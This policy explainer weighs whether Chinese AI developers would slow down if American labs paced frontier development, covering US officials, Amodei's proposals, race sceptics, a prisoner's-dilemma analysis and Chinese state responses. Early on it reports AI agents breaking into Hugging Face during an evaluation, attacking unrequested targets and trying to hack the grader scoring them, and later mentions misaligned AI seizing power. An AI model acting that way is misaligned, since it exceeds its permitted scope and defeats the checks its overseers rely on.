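# China's stance on frontier AI, and whether Chinese developers would slow down if the United States did

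## What is being asked, and the events that made it urgent

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. In the second half of 2026, several of the American companies publicly called, with qualifications, for slower development. The standard objection in Washington is that China would not follow. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

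People tend to use that sentence to make two different claims. The milder one is that American restraint is pointless, because Chinese developers would reach the same capabilities just by carrying on, and the same dangers would arrive a little later and from elsewhere. The stronger one is that restraint is dangerous, because Chinese developers would overtake American ones and an authoritarian state would hold the better systems.

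People who want to slow down accept part of this. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in September that democracies can slow only as far as the American lead over China allows. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, discussed that sentence in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

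Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models without stopping it. A pause is a temporary stop, by one or more countries, to the training of more capable models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, though definitions vary. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building their more capable successors. Compute is the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run models. The United States tries to keep compute from China through export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment there. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and American officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. Many Chinese developers also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download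 and run, and which nobody can recall afterwards.

### From the Hugging Face breach to the essays of 30 November

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during an evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models the same month. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training new models and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards.

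Hajdari (2026) reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" open letter within about a week of the disclosure. The total later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to back international efforts to pace automated AI development, but did not say how. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter afterwards.

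In an essay published on September 12, Amodei proposed a plan and gave two reasons for having changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because, he wrote, it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam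 Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed.

President Trump rejected a slowdown. He told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported on 14 September. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reported that Trump presented the campaign for a slowdown as a plot that benefits China, while Chinese state media presented it as an American strategy to contain China. Yet the Trump administration was already holding American models back. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, officials had been running what amounted to a secret licensing system, and their export restrictions had taken two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks. The system exempted Chinese open-weight models.

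According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models later in September for safety and security work, and afterwards said this came at a "real competitive cost". The month ended with a Trump–Xi summit, after which the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The main American developers also signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls at the end of the month.

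Measurements from inside Anthropic then gave some support to Amodei's first reason. Anthropic had invited the evaluation group METR to examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI. The Associated Press described the finding in a story that WPXI published as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

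Two more essays appeared on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a federal law and listed what Anthropic had done on its own. The company has delayed pretraining of its next models from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei wanted the time to better protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to improve later models. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*,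 Constantin (2026) added that more than 100 further staff were moving to safety and security work, and that a day earlier Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published theirs, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. It proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which could rise as safeguards improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and the first test would be whether they can still monitor what a model is doing. The proposal built on an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

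Most recently, US officials met on 3 December with the companies that signed the White House accord. They set deadlines of the end of the year for an internal team and an outside auditor for model safety, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these measures limits how fast a company may train models. Meanwhile, in Hong Kong, senior Chinese advisers on AI rejected calls from Anthropic and OpenAI executives to slow down, as The Free Press Journal reported in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

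### Four kinds of American restraint

"Slowing down" covers proposals of very different size, and the objection about China bears on them unequally.

The only delays so far have been short and voluntary, with the same company deciding when to start and when to stop. Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. On that figure, a six-week delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead if the company did nothing else in the meantime. But Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports a note in which Amodei conceded that this research will make up part of the lost time. Amodei also has a stake in the estimate of the lead, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for export controls.

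Outsiders cannot check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that both the old date and the new one come only from Anthropic's documents. The company had already told investors, in its share prospectus of 26 October, that it was postponing a pretraining run by more than a month. The commentary accepts that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products through the autumn, and it decides for itself which research must wait 14 days and which is safety research that need not. If an American reader cannot confirm the delay, a Chinese developer cannot either, and has little reason to plan around it.

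Amodei wants Congress to require every American developer to wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a more capable successor. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing this to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away. He would also let the government halt the development of a model too powerful to contain easily. Such a law would remove the fear of losing ground to other American developers, but not to Chinese ones. The wait would recur with every generation of models, so the lost time would add up. Each wait is between a sixth and a half of Amodei's six to twelve months, though the real loss would be smaller, because people and older models could go on working.

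Amodei's answer is to pair the speed limit with measures that hold China back: tighter export controls, a block on Chinese use of foreign data centres, and action against theft and distillation. He calls the combination "the best of both worlds" in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). It is uncertain whether Congress would pass the speed limit. Congress was divided and inactive in September, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), but the Democratic victories in the November midterms have since made a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

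Bessent's objection is aimed at a long one-sided pause, in which the United States stops training more capable models for longer than its lead lasts. Neither Amodei nor Altman has proposed one. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns China. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes Amodei to mean a pause that China does not join, and complains that he never says whether he would want a worldwide one. The complaint is fair, because someone who would also refuse a worldwide pause is not being held back by China.

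If China refused a mutual, verified limit, the United States would be free to carry on, so "the Chinese won't pause" is not a reason against offering the deal. The worry is instead that China might agree and then cheat. According to the Indian Express, Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and tests of powerful models before release, and work up to a common speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify. He also wants to widen the American lead over the next three to five years to have more room to negotiate later. The Center for American Progress would rather start now, and argues that the two sides don't need to trust each other as long as each understands the danger to itself. The two positions conflict because Beijing objects to the export controls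 that widen the American lead.

### What "China slows down" could mean

The other half of the claim, about Chinese developers slowing down, is just as vague. They could start large training runs later or make them smaller. They could delay releasing finished models or keep the weights private. Or they could keep to their planned pace rather than speed up to exploit an American delay.

A developer can delay a model's release without slowing its training. Hajdari notes that Chinese models already have to pass government reviews of safety and content before release, and a stricter review would delay the product without affecting the training run. American restraint has also taken both forms. Anthropic postponed a training run and, separately, held back the general release of some finished models. Releases are much easier to observe than training, so a promise about releases is easier to check.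 It is probably also less valuable, since a developer can use a model for its own research before anyone outside has seen it.

For a short American delay, the third meaning may be all that matters. If Chinese developers neither speed up nor slow down, the United States loses at most six weeks from a six-week delay. It would lose more only if those developers had spare resources, such as idle chips, unspent money or engineers they could move. A developer already training on every chip it can get would be unable to speed up, and an outside observer could easily confuse that with a decision to hold back.

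### Who decides in China

"China" in this argument refers to at least four groups of people. The most powerful is the Communist Party leadership: Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee, with Party commissions under them that steer fields such as technology and cyberspace. Its first interest is to stay in power. Advanced AI could help by bringing growth and military strength, but a system out of control could threaten the Party's rule. The Center for American Progress suspects that Chinese leaders think such a system would most likely come from an American laboratory that is rushing, and believe they have their own developers under control. Beijing has not confirmed this inference.

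The ministries turn the leadership's policy into plans and subsidies, and much of their effort goes into diffusion, the spread of existing AI through industry, government and daily life. The industry ministry said at a press conference in early December that more than 30% of large industrial firms now use AI in production (*Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, 2026). It also promised work on high-performance chips and fundamental algorithms. The National Data Administration, a newer agency, has helped 106 industry consortia build datasets. Officials with targets like these could accept slower frontier development for some time, provided that factories kept adopting existing models.

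The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is also the office of the Party's cyberspace commission. It is responsible for the content AI services give the Chinese public, so it focuses on political content and on the point at which services are released. China still has no comprehensive AI law, though Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

Chinese AI developers have different businesses and goals. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said its goal is AGI. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and its open-weight Qwen models bring in customers. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, can pay for its models with advertising revenue. Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are younger firms that depend on their models and need each new one to attract users and investors. Xiaomi wants AI for its phones and cars. Huawei matters mostly for its chips,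 which Chinese developers use when they cannot get Nvidia's. American export controls make those chips harder for Huawei to manufacture but also increase demand for them.

Getting all of these firms to slow training would probably take an order from the Party leadership, since any firm that slowed alone would fall behind the others. The Party can give such orders. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Slowing releases would take less intervention, because the cyberspace regulator can delay approvals. Even without an official decision, a firm may not take advantage of an American delay, because it has no spare chips or because its customers are content with the model they have.

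## Two outside accounts: China would press ahead, or China is not in that race

People outside China explain the conduct of these leaders and firms in two main ways. Most American officials and the heads of several large laboratories think China's leaders want first place in AI and would take it if America slowed (the press-ahead account). Race sceptics, most of them researchers and policy analysts, argue that China is not in the race Americans have in mind, and that American companies are mostly racing each other.

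### China would press ahead

In terms its holders would accept, the press-ahead account runs like this:

1. China's leaders want their country to lead the world in AI, and they have put money and policy behind that aim.
2. Chinese developers are close enough to take the lead if American developers slow by more than their present margin.
3. Whoever leads in sufficiently advanced AI can turn the lead into lasting military and political power.
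4. That power would do far more harm in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party than in the hands of democracies.
5. America can therefore slow only as far as its lead allows, and should make the lead as large as possible.

The argument depends most on the claim that a lead in AI turns into lasting power. Countries often lose technological leads and sometimes win them back. If AI were like electric cars, America would lose money and customers during a year in second place. Falling behind is intolerable only if the loser can never catch up.

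*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI systems can do most AI research, the leading developer improves faster than those behind, so even a small gap grows. The leading country then uses its systems to design weapons its rivals cannot counter, such as missile defences good enough to defeat nuclear deterrence, or cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation. Finally, it uses threats or force to stop all other countries' AI programmes. Believers also assume that the winner will be able to control the AI it has built. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* was reportedly read in Washington policy circles, thought it plausible that a lead of months could be decisive.

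Officials tend to state the conclusion without the reasoning behind it. On 8 September, Bessent said that the Chinese would not pause and that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Bloomberg interpreted the remarks as aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes (*US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins AI race*, carried by the Straits Times). He added that even Israel's Iron Dome and America's own defences would not matter if China won (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). In June he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He told a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", and warned it against letting the large laboratories capture their regulators (Yeni Safak, *US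 balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

Trump says America is leading China in AI and should keep it that way, because whoever wins AI wins (Chen, in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*). David Sacks, formerly his chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes that line in order to dispute it. Senators from both parties say similar things. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on how arms-race language weakens AI regulation, quotes Ted Cruz, a Republican, saying that America has to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, saying "we want to win against China".

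These people do not all mean the same thing by winning. Sacks has described victory as a world that runs on American chips and software, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If winning means market share, a pause in training more capable models would threaten that share only gradually, because American companies could keep selling their existing models. Bessent's talk of useless missile defences makes sense only if he assumes something like the dominance doctrine.

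Talks with Beijing have not changed the policy. In November, Bessent said the dialogue that followed the Trump–Xi summit would let the two governments compare ways of testing models before release. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

### Amodei's bound and Anthropic's 2028

Amodei accepts most of the press-ahead account but still wants to slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage from the September essay in which he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He argues that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are taking care to prevent, and that if those projects escaped the risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He told CBS News that the possibility of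 China not slowing down was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal.

He reasons that if Chinese developers trail by a certain number of months and keep up their speed, American developers can lose up to that many months to pacing without falling behind. If they lose more, the Chinese projects, which he describes as "unpaced", pull ahead. He infers that democracies should first widen their lead, so that they can slow down for longer.

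Amodei also wrote in September that even an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so American developers slowing down alone could gain at most the lower end of that extra time, and doing so would use up their lead. A longer delay would require a wider lead or a slowdown in China too. This limit assumes that Chinese speed doesn't depend on American speed. If Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones, an American delay would slow them as well, and American developers could delay for longer than their current lead without falling behind.

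Anthropic had already asked for the wider lead in May, four months before Amodei called for pacing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In one, Washington has tightened export controls, stopped most chip smuggling and distillation, and promoted American AI at home and abroad. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. China has nothing comparable to that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies write the rules for AI, researchers keep moving to where the frontier is, and Washington has leverage to bring Beijing into safety agreements.

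In the other future, Washington leaves the loopholes open. Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, and the Party deploys them in industry, the army and the security services faster than America does. Chinese hackers get into more critical infrastructure, and cheap data centres from Huawei and Alibaba spread through poorer countries.

Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, and presents the figure as something good policy may be able to secure. Neither future includes a deliberate American slowdown. Chinese models in the bad future are still slightly worse than American ones, which is strange given the fear of being overtaken. The introduction mentions China "even overtaking America", but the damage in the scenario comes from wider and quicker use of models that are nearly as good. Anthropic also objects to the word "race", because it suggests a finish line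 after which one side has won for good. This view differs from the dominance doctrine, although Anthropic does argue that a lead in compute compounds into a durable lead in AI.

Anthropic argues for a big lead over China partly because a close race makes companies release models sooner and test them less, and makes governments hesitate to regulate. A side with a comfortable lead has more room to be careful. Anthropic's hawkishness on China is therefore tied to its worries about safety, and is not just a cover for dropping them.

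Still, the laboratories have commercial interests at stake. Chinese developers offer models nearly as strong as American ones for a fraction of the price, and the restrictions that Anthropic requests would weaken those competitors. Anthropic filed a draft for a share listing in June. That same month, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticised Amodei's plan for democracies to wall themselves off from autocracies. Tarun Chhabra, who earlier held a technology post in the Biden White House, told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most significant controllable factor that could let the Party close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). Nvidia, which wants to sell those chips to China, calls the controls misguided. Each company describes the national interest in a way that matches its own interest, so the claims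 need checking against evidence from other sources.

### The race is mostly American

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, called the race with China "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. He argues that the contest to build AGI is mainly one between American companies, and that the story of a Chinese state racing for decisive advantage could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. With the work of others who share his view, the case runs:

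1. The developers who are spending on the scale that a race to AGI demands are nearly all American.
2. China's government treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and has not organised a national effort to reach AGI first.
3. American companies promoted the story of a race with China, and it has brought them contracts and lighter regulation.
4. Acting on the story could make it true, because an America that openly seeks dominance gives Chinese leaders a reason to race.
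5. America could therefore slow down at less risk than officials claim, and racing is the more dangerous course.

The sceptics' case depends mostly on the claim about China's government. Companies might profit from talk of a race even if the race is real, and American spending might far exceed Chinese spending because China is in the race but losing. If the Party leadership did want AGI first and lacked only chips, little of the sceptics' case would remain except the warning about danger.

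In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh grants that AI may at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely and make it global. He and Amodei could therefore agree about what a decisive lead would mean and still disagree about whether Beijing is seeking one.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written for Transformer by one of his co-authors, traces the history of the story. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors when they questioned him about Facebook's handling of personal data. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of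 powerful models, said it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times, to support every one of its proposals.

The author concedes that some of the people who tell the story believe it. The history shows who gained from the story, but it does not show that the story is false. A smaller part of the article covers direct evidence about China. Beijing's main plan for AI does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, as a serious state programme would have to. Zhipu raised about $2 billion through its funding rounds and share listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for some of the think-tank work that the article connects to the export controls.

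Some people with little interest in slowing AI down reach some of the same conclusions. One is Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart 2025), he takes up a question that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon put to a panel: if the frontier laboratories are right about what AI will do, why does Xi Jinping tolerate an American lead? Krejsa said that in Xi's place he would find it nearly intolerable. Rinehart answers that Chinese leaders are measuring something else. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi told colleagues to keep development "application-oriented" and talked about data, industry and markets. Rinehart worries that China will do well out of this approach while Americans argue about AGI.

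His evidence is now a year and a half old. In spring 2025, a leader could doubt the labs' predictions with little risk. Amodei says AI began to speed up AI research sharply only in the summer of 2026. Xi's calm before then is weak evidence of how he would react afterward.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution writes in *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the physical integration of AI. They get more out of each chip, for instance by storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. They give models away to win users, and they put AI into phones, cars, delivery drones and humanoid robots. The four biggest American cloud companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for this year alone. Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

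Chan names exceptions, including DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who do talk about AGI. He also says Chinese firms fit the pattern partly out of necessity, because export controls and weaker finances make it nearly impossible for them to match American compute. That complicates the sceptics' case, since a company that economises because it cannot get chips may want to reach the frontier as much as any other, and would behave differently if it had more chips.

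### Would racing make sense even against a rival?

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in America's interest, even if most of what advocates of a race believe is true. They define racing as acting on AI mainly to reach AGI before others do. They say the case for racing rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it alone gives a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to take control over everyone else; national security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is racing or probably will.

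Advocates of a race also argue that slowing AI would slow safety work, because alignment research needs capable models to study and to use as assistants. Amodei raised this kind of objection to the pause proposed in 2023, but has since dropped it.

On these assumptions, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's scores, with the United States and China in place of their two unnamed agents. Only the order of the scores matters.

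| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| **The United States races** | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

The United States scores higher by racing, whatever China does. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same goes for China, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. This is the most exact form of the argument that "the Chinese won't pause", and it does not require Chinese leaders to be especially ambitious or malicious.

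Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the scores. Racing means trading safety for speed, and they list five ways that could end in catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Misaligned AI could seize power. A group in control of obedient AI could misuse it. A rival could start a war to prevent the winner from dominating it. A series of smaller disruptions could bring society down, or people could gradually hand over control to AI under competitive pressure. These hypotheses rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one does not rule out the others. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest.

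Suppose the dangers reduce the table's score for racing alone from 4 to 2.5. The United States then does better by holding back if China holds back (3 against 2.5) and by racing if China races (2 against 0), so each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. And if a race between the two is so dangerous that it scores below 0, holding back is better whatever China does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that America can influence what China does through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. This October, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warned that America could lose the race, that the race could set off a war, and that both countries could lose control of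 what they build. They add that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The "yet" is important because China could start racing later.

### What each side can answer

The best reply to the sceptics is that a Chinese developer could pass a competitor that has stopped without racing. Nearly all the evidence about Chinese priorities shows what Chinese firms and officials do while America is ahead and moving fast, not what they would do if the lead were within reach. Liang and Wu already want AGI and their models are months behind, so if America paused for long enough, they would catch up just by continuing to work.

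Aschenbrenner expected the Party to "wake up" to AGI at some point. A strong enough American model might prompt this. Anthropic's paper quotes a Chinese security analyst who responded to the company's Mythos model by writing that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. One analyst's alarm is slight evidence about the leadership, but it is the kind of reaction we would expect if the press-ahead account is right.

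Sceptics can answer that "just kept working" leaves out a good deal of American help. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China's lag would roughly double if its developers could not follow American ones, and concludes that a US slowdown is more compatible with keeping the US lead than many people think.

They can also point out that no American lead ever seems large enough. Qian lists the reasons people in Washington give for fearing a Chinese surge despite the evidence that Chinese models are behind. One is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Another is that Chinese surveillance yields better training data, but Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, and developers in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, internet.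 Qian concludes that the obstacle to pacing is largely psychological. If so, extending the lead from six months to the two years in Anthropic's better scenario might not make Washington more willing to slow down.

Bauschard, who writes about education and competitive debate, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues. His complaint is about the step from a lead to domination, which he calls an "incomplete link chain". A better model does not build drones. Somebody has to mine the minerals, run the factories and train the units, and it matters whether the advantage is in attack or defence and whether it survives the next model release. He also catches an inconsistency. Amodei fears that advanced AI will escape human control, yet when he turns to China he pictures the same systems as obedient weapons of a state. (Amodei does mention that Chinese projects run alignment risks,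 so he hasn't forgotten the point, but the military threat he describes does assume obedience.)

An overwhelming American lead might itself provoke the conflict. Bauschard cites a warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Washington therefore takes a greater risk in acting on the dominance doctrine the more firmly Chinese leaders believe in it.

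There is less evidence for the claim that talk of a race is self-fulfilling. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's AI plan came out in 2025. The plan's first line says that America is in a race for global dominance in AI, and one Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's testimony, though that person was in a position to know, and it doesn't show whether such talk reaches the people who set policy in Beijing.

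### Diffusion as a rival bet

Both accounts tend to treat adoption as the modest option for a country that isn't trying for the frontier. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* suggests that Beijing may have made a sincere and possibly correct judgment about where the benefits of AI will end up. In this view, AI resembles electricity, whose rewards went largely to the people who found uses for it. The essay takes the comparison from Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese entrepreneur and scientist who thinks AGI is decades or centuries away, if it is possible at all. It warns against assuming that China's government agrees with him, and finds that the government has not yet settled on a single approach.

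Local subsidies suggest that industrial use of AI is a higher priority than open models. Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for an AI product used in manufacturing or heavy industry. China has won other markets by selling good-enough products very cheaply, and according to the essay, Americans will be surprised again if they judge AI only by the best model.

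Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls a similar plan "fast follow". Under this plan, China accepts a lag of a year or two in models while it spends about ten years catching up in chips. Meanwhile it uses its models in robots, drones and missile targeting, on the theory that a slightly weaker AI in ten thousand machines beats a stronger one that answers questions in a data centre. The plan makes sense only as long as China's leaders don't expect recursive self-improvement to make a one-year lag permanent.

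If Chinese officials are betting on diffusion, they don't need to respond to an American slowdown by slowing down or speeding up, and can keep installing the models they have. A pause might even suit them, because the models already used in Chinese factories would take longer to go out of date. Opponents of pacing conclude that if China is better at everything except the frontier, the frontier is the one advantage America must not give up, which Qian records as one of several fears. Anthropic's bad future, in which Chinese models are slightly inferior but widely used, is a version of the same worry.

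### Where the accounts part

Nobody can yet observe whether a lead in AI would turn into lasting power. Four other disagreements concern matters of fact in the present:

- **What China's leaders are aiming at.** The press-ahead account needs them to want the frontier, or at least to take it when it comes within reach. For the sceptics it is enough that they are content to follow for now and would not treat an American pause as their chance.
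- **How much force Chinese regulation has.** Amodei expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies prevent. American Affairs describes a state that regulates algorithms more actively than Washington does. Rules that Beijing would waive for a strategic prize offer little reassurance; rules that already delay powerful models would slow Chinese developers whatever America did.
- **How far Chinese progress depends on American work.** Amodei's bound holds in full only if Chinese developers can keep their speed without new American models, methods and chips. The more they need these, the longer America can slow before losing its lead.
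- **How strongly world markets pull on Chinese firms.** Companies that depend on foreign customers have a reason to meet foreign safety standards. They also have a reason to hurry, if an American delay leaves those customers looking for a better model.

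## China's own case against an American-led slowdown

Chinese officials, state newspapers and government advisers have responded to American calls for a slowdown by saying that development comes first, because countries need the growth and public benefits AI brings. They accept that some AI systems could be dangerous, and want safety rules to restrict those systems rather than the whole field. They also say the proposed slowdown is containment, because the people proposing it want to keep chips from China and widen the American lead.

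If Chinese leaders mainly object to containment, they would refuse a deal that restricted China more than the United States but might accept one that restricted both equally. They would refuse almost any deal if they put development before everything else.

### The replies of 14 September

Amodei published his first essay on a Saturday. By the following Monday, 14 September, two Chinese ministries and two state newspapers had replied.

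The Foreign Ministry gave the mildest reply. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) notes that a reporter asked the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. He also called for open and inclusive development, but in the published accounts he says nothing about how fast Chinese developers will go.

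The commerce ministry went further, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Trump had dismissed the idea of slowing down a day earlier.

An editorial in China Daily, the state-owned English-language newspaper, called the three American executives' agreement "a coordinated play". According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the editorial said the executives aimed to blunt China's advance, get favourable policy at home and keep investors keen on American AI. It also compared the plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it said China and the United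 States should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone, and suggested the AI dialogue then being planned as a place to start.

Global Times, a nationalist tabloid in the People's Daily group, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Its editorial, which Mint quotes at length, accused Amodei of wanting to shut China out of global AI governance. It also said that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control", a safety argument that makes sense only if control could be lost.

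Beijing had been accusing the United States of containment for some time. In April, when American officials accused Chinese developers of taking intellectual property from American laboratories, Guo called the claims "utterly groundless" and told Washington to stop its technological coercion, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

### Why the chip controls gave Beijing its argument

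In his essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Qian quotes another line, in which Amodei says a key part of pacing is to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible".

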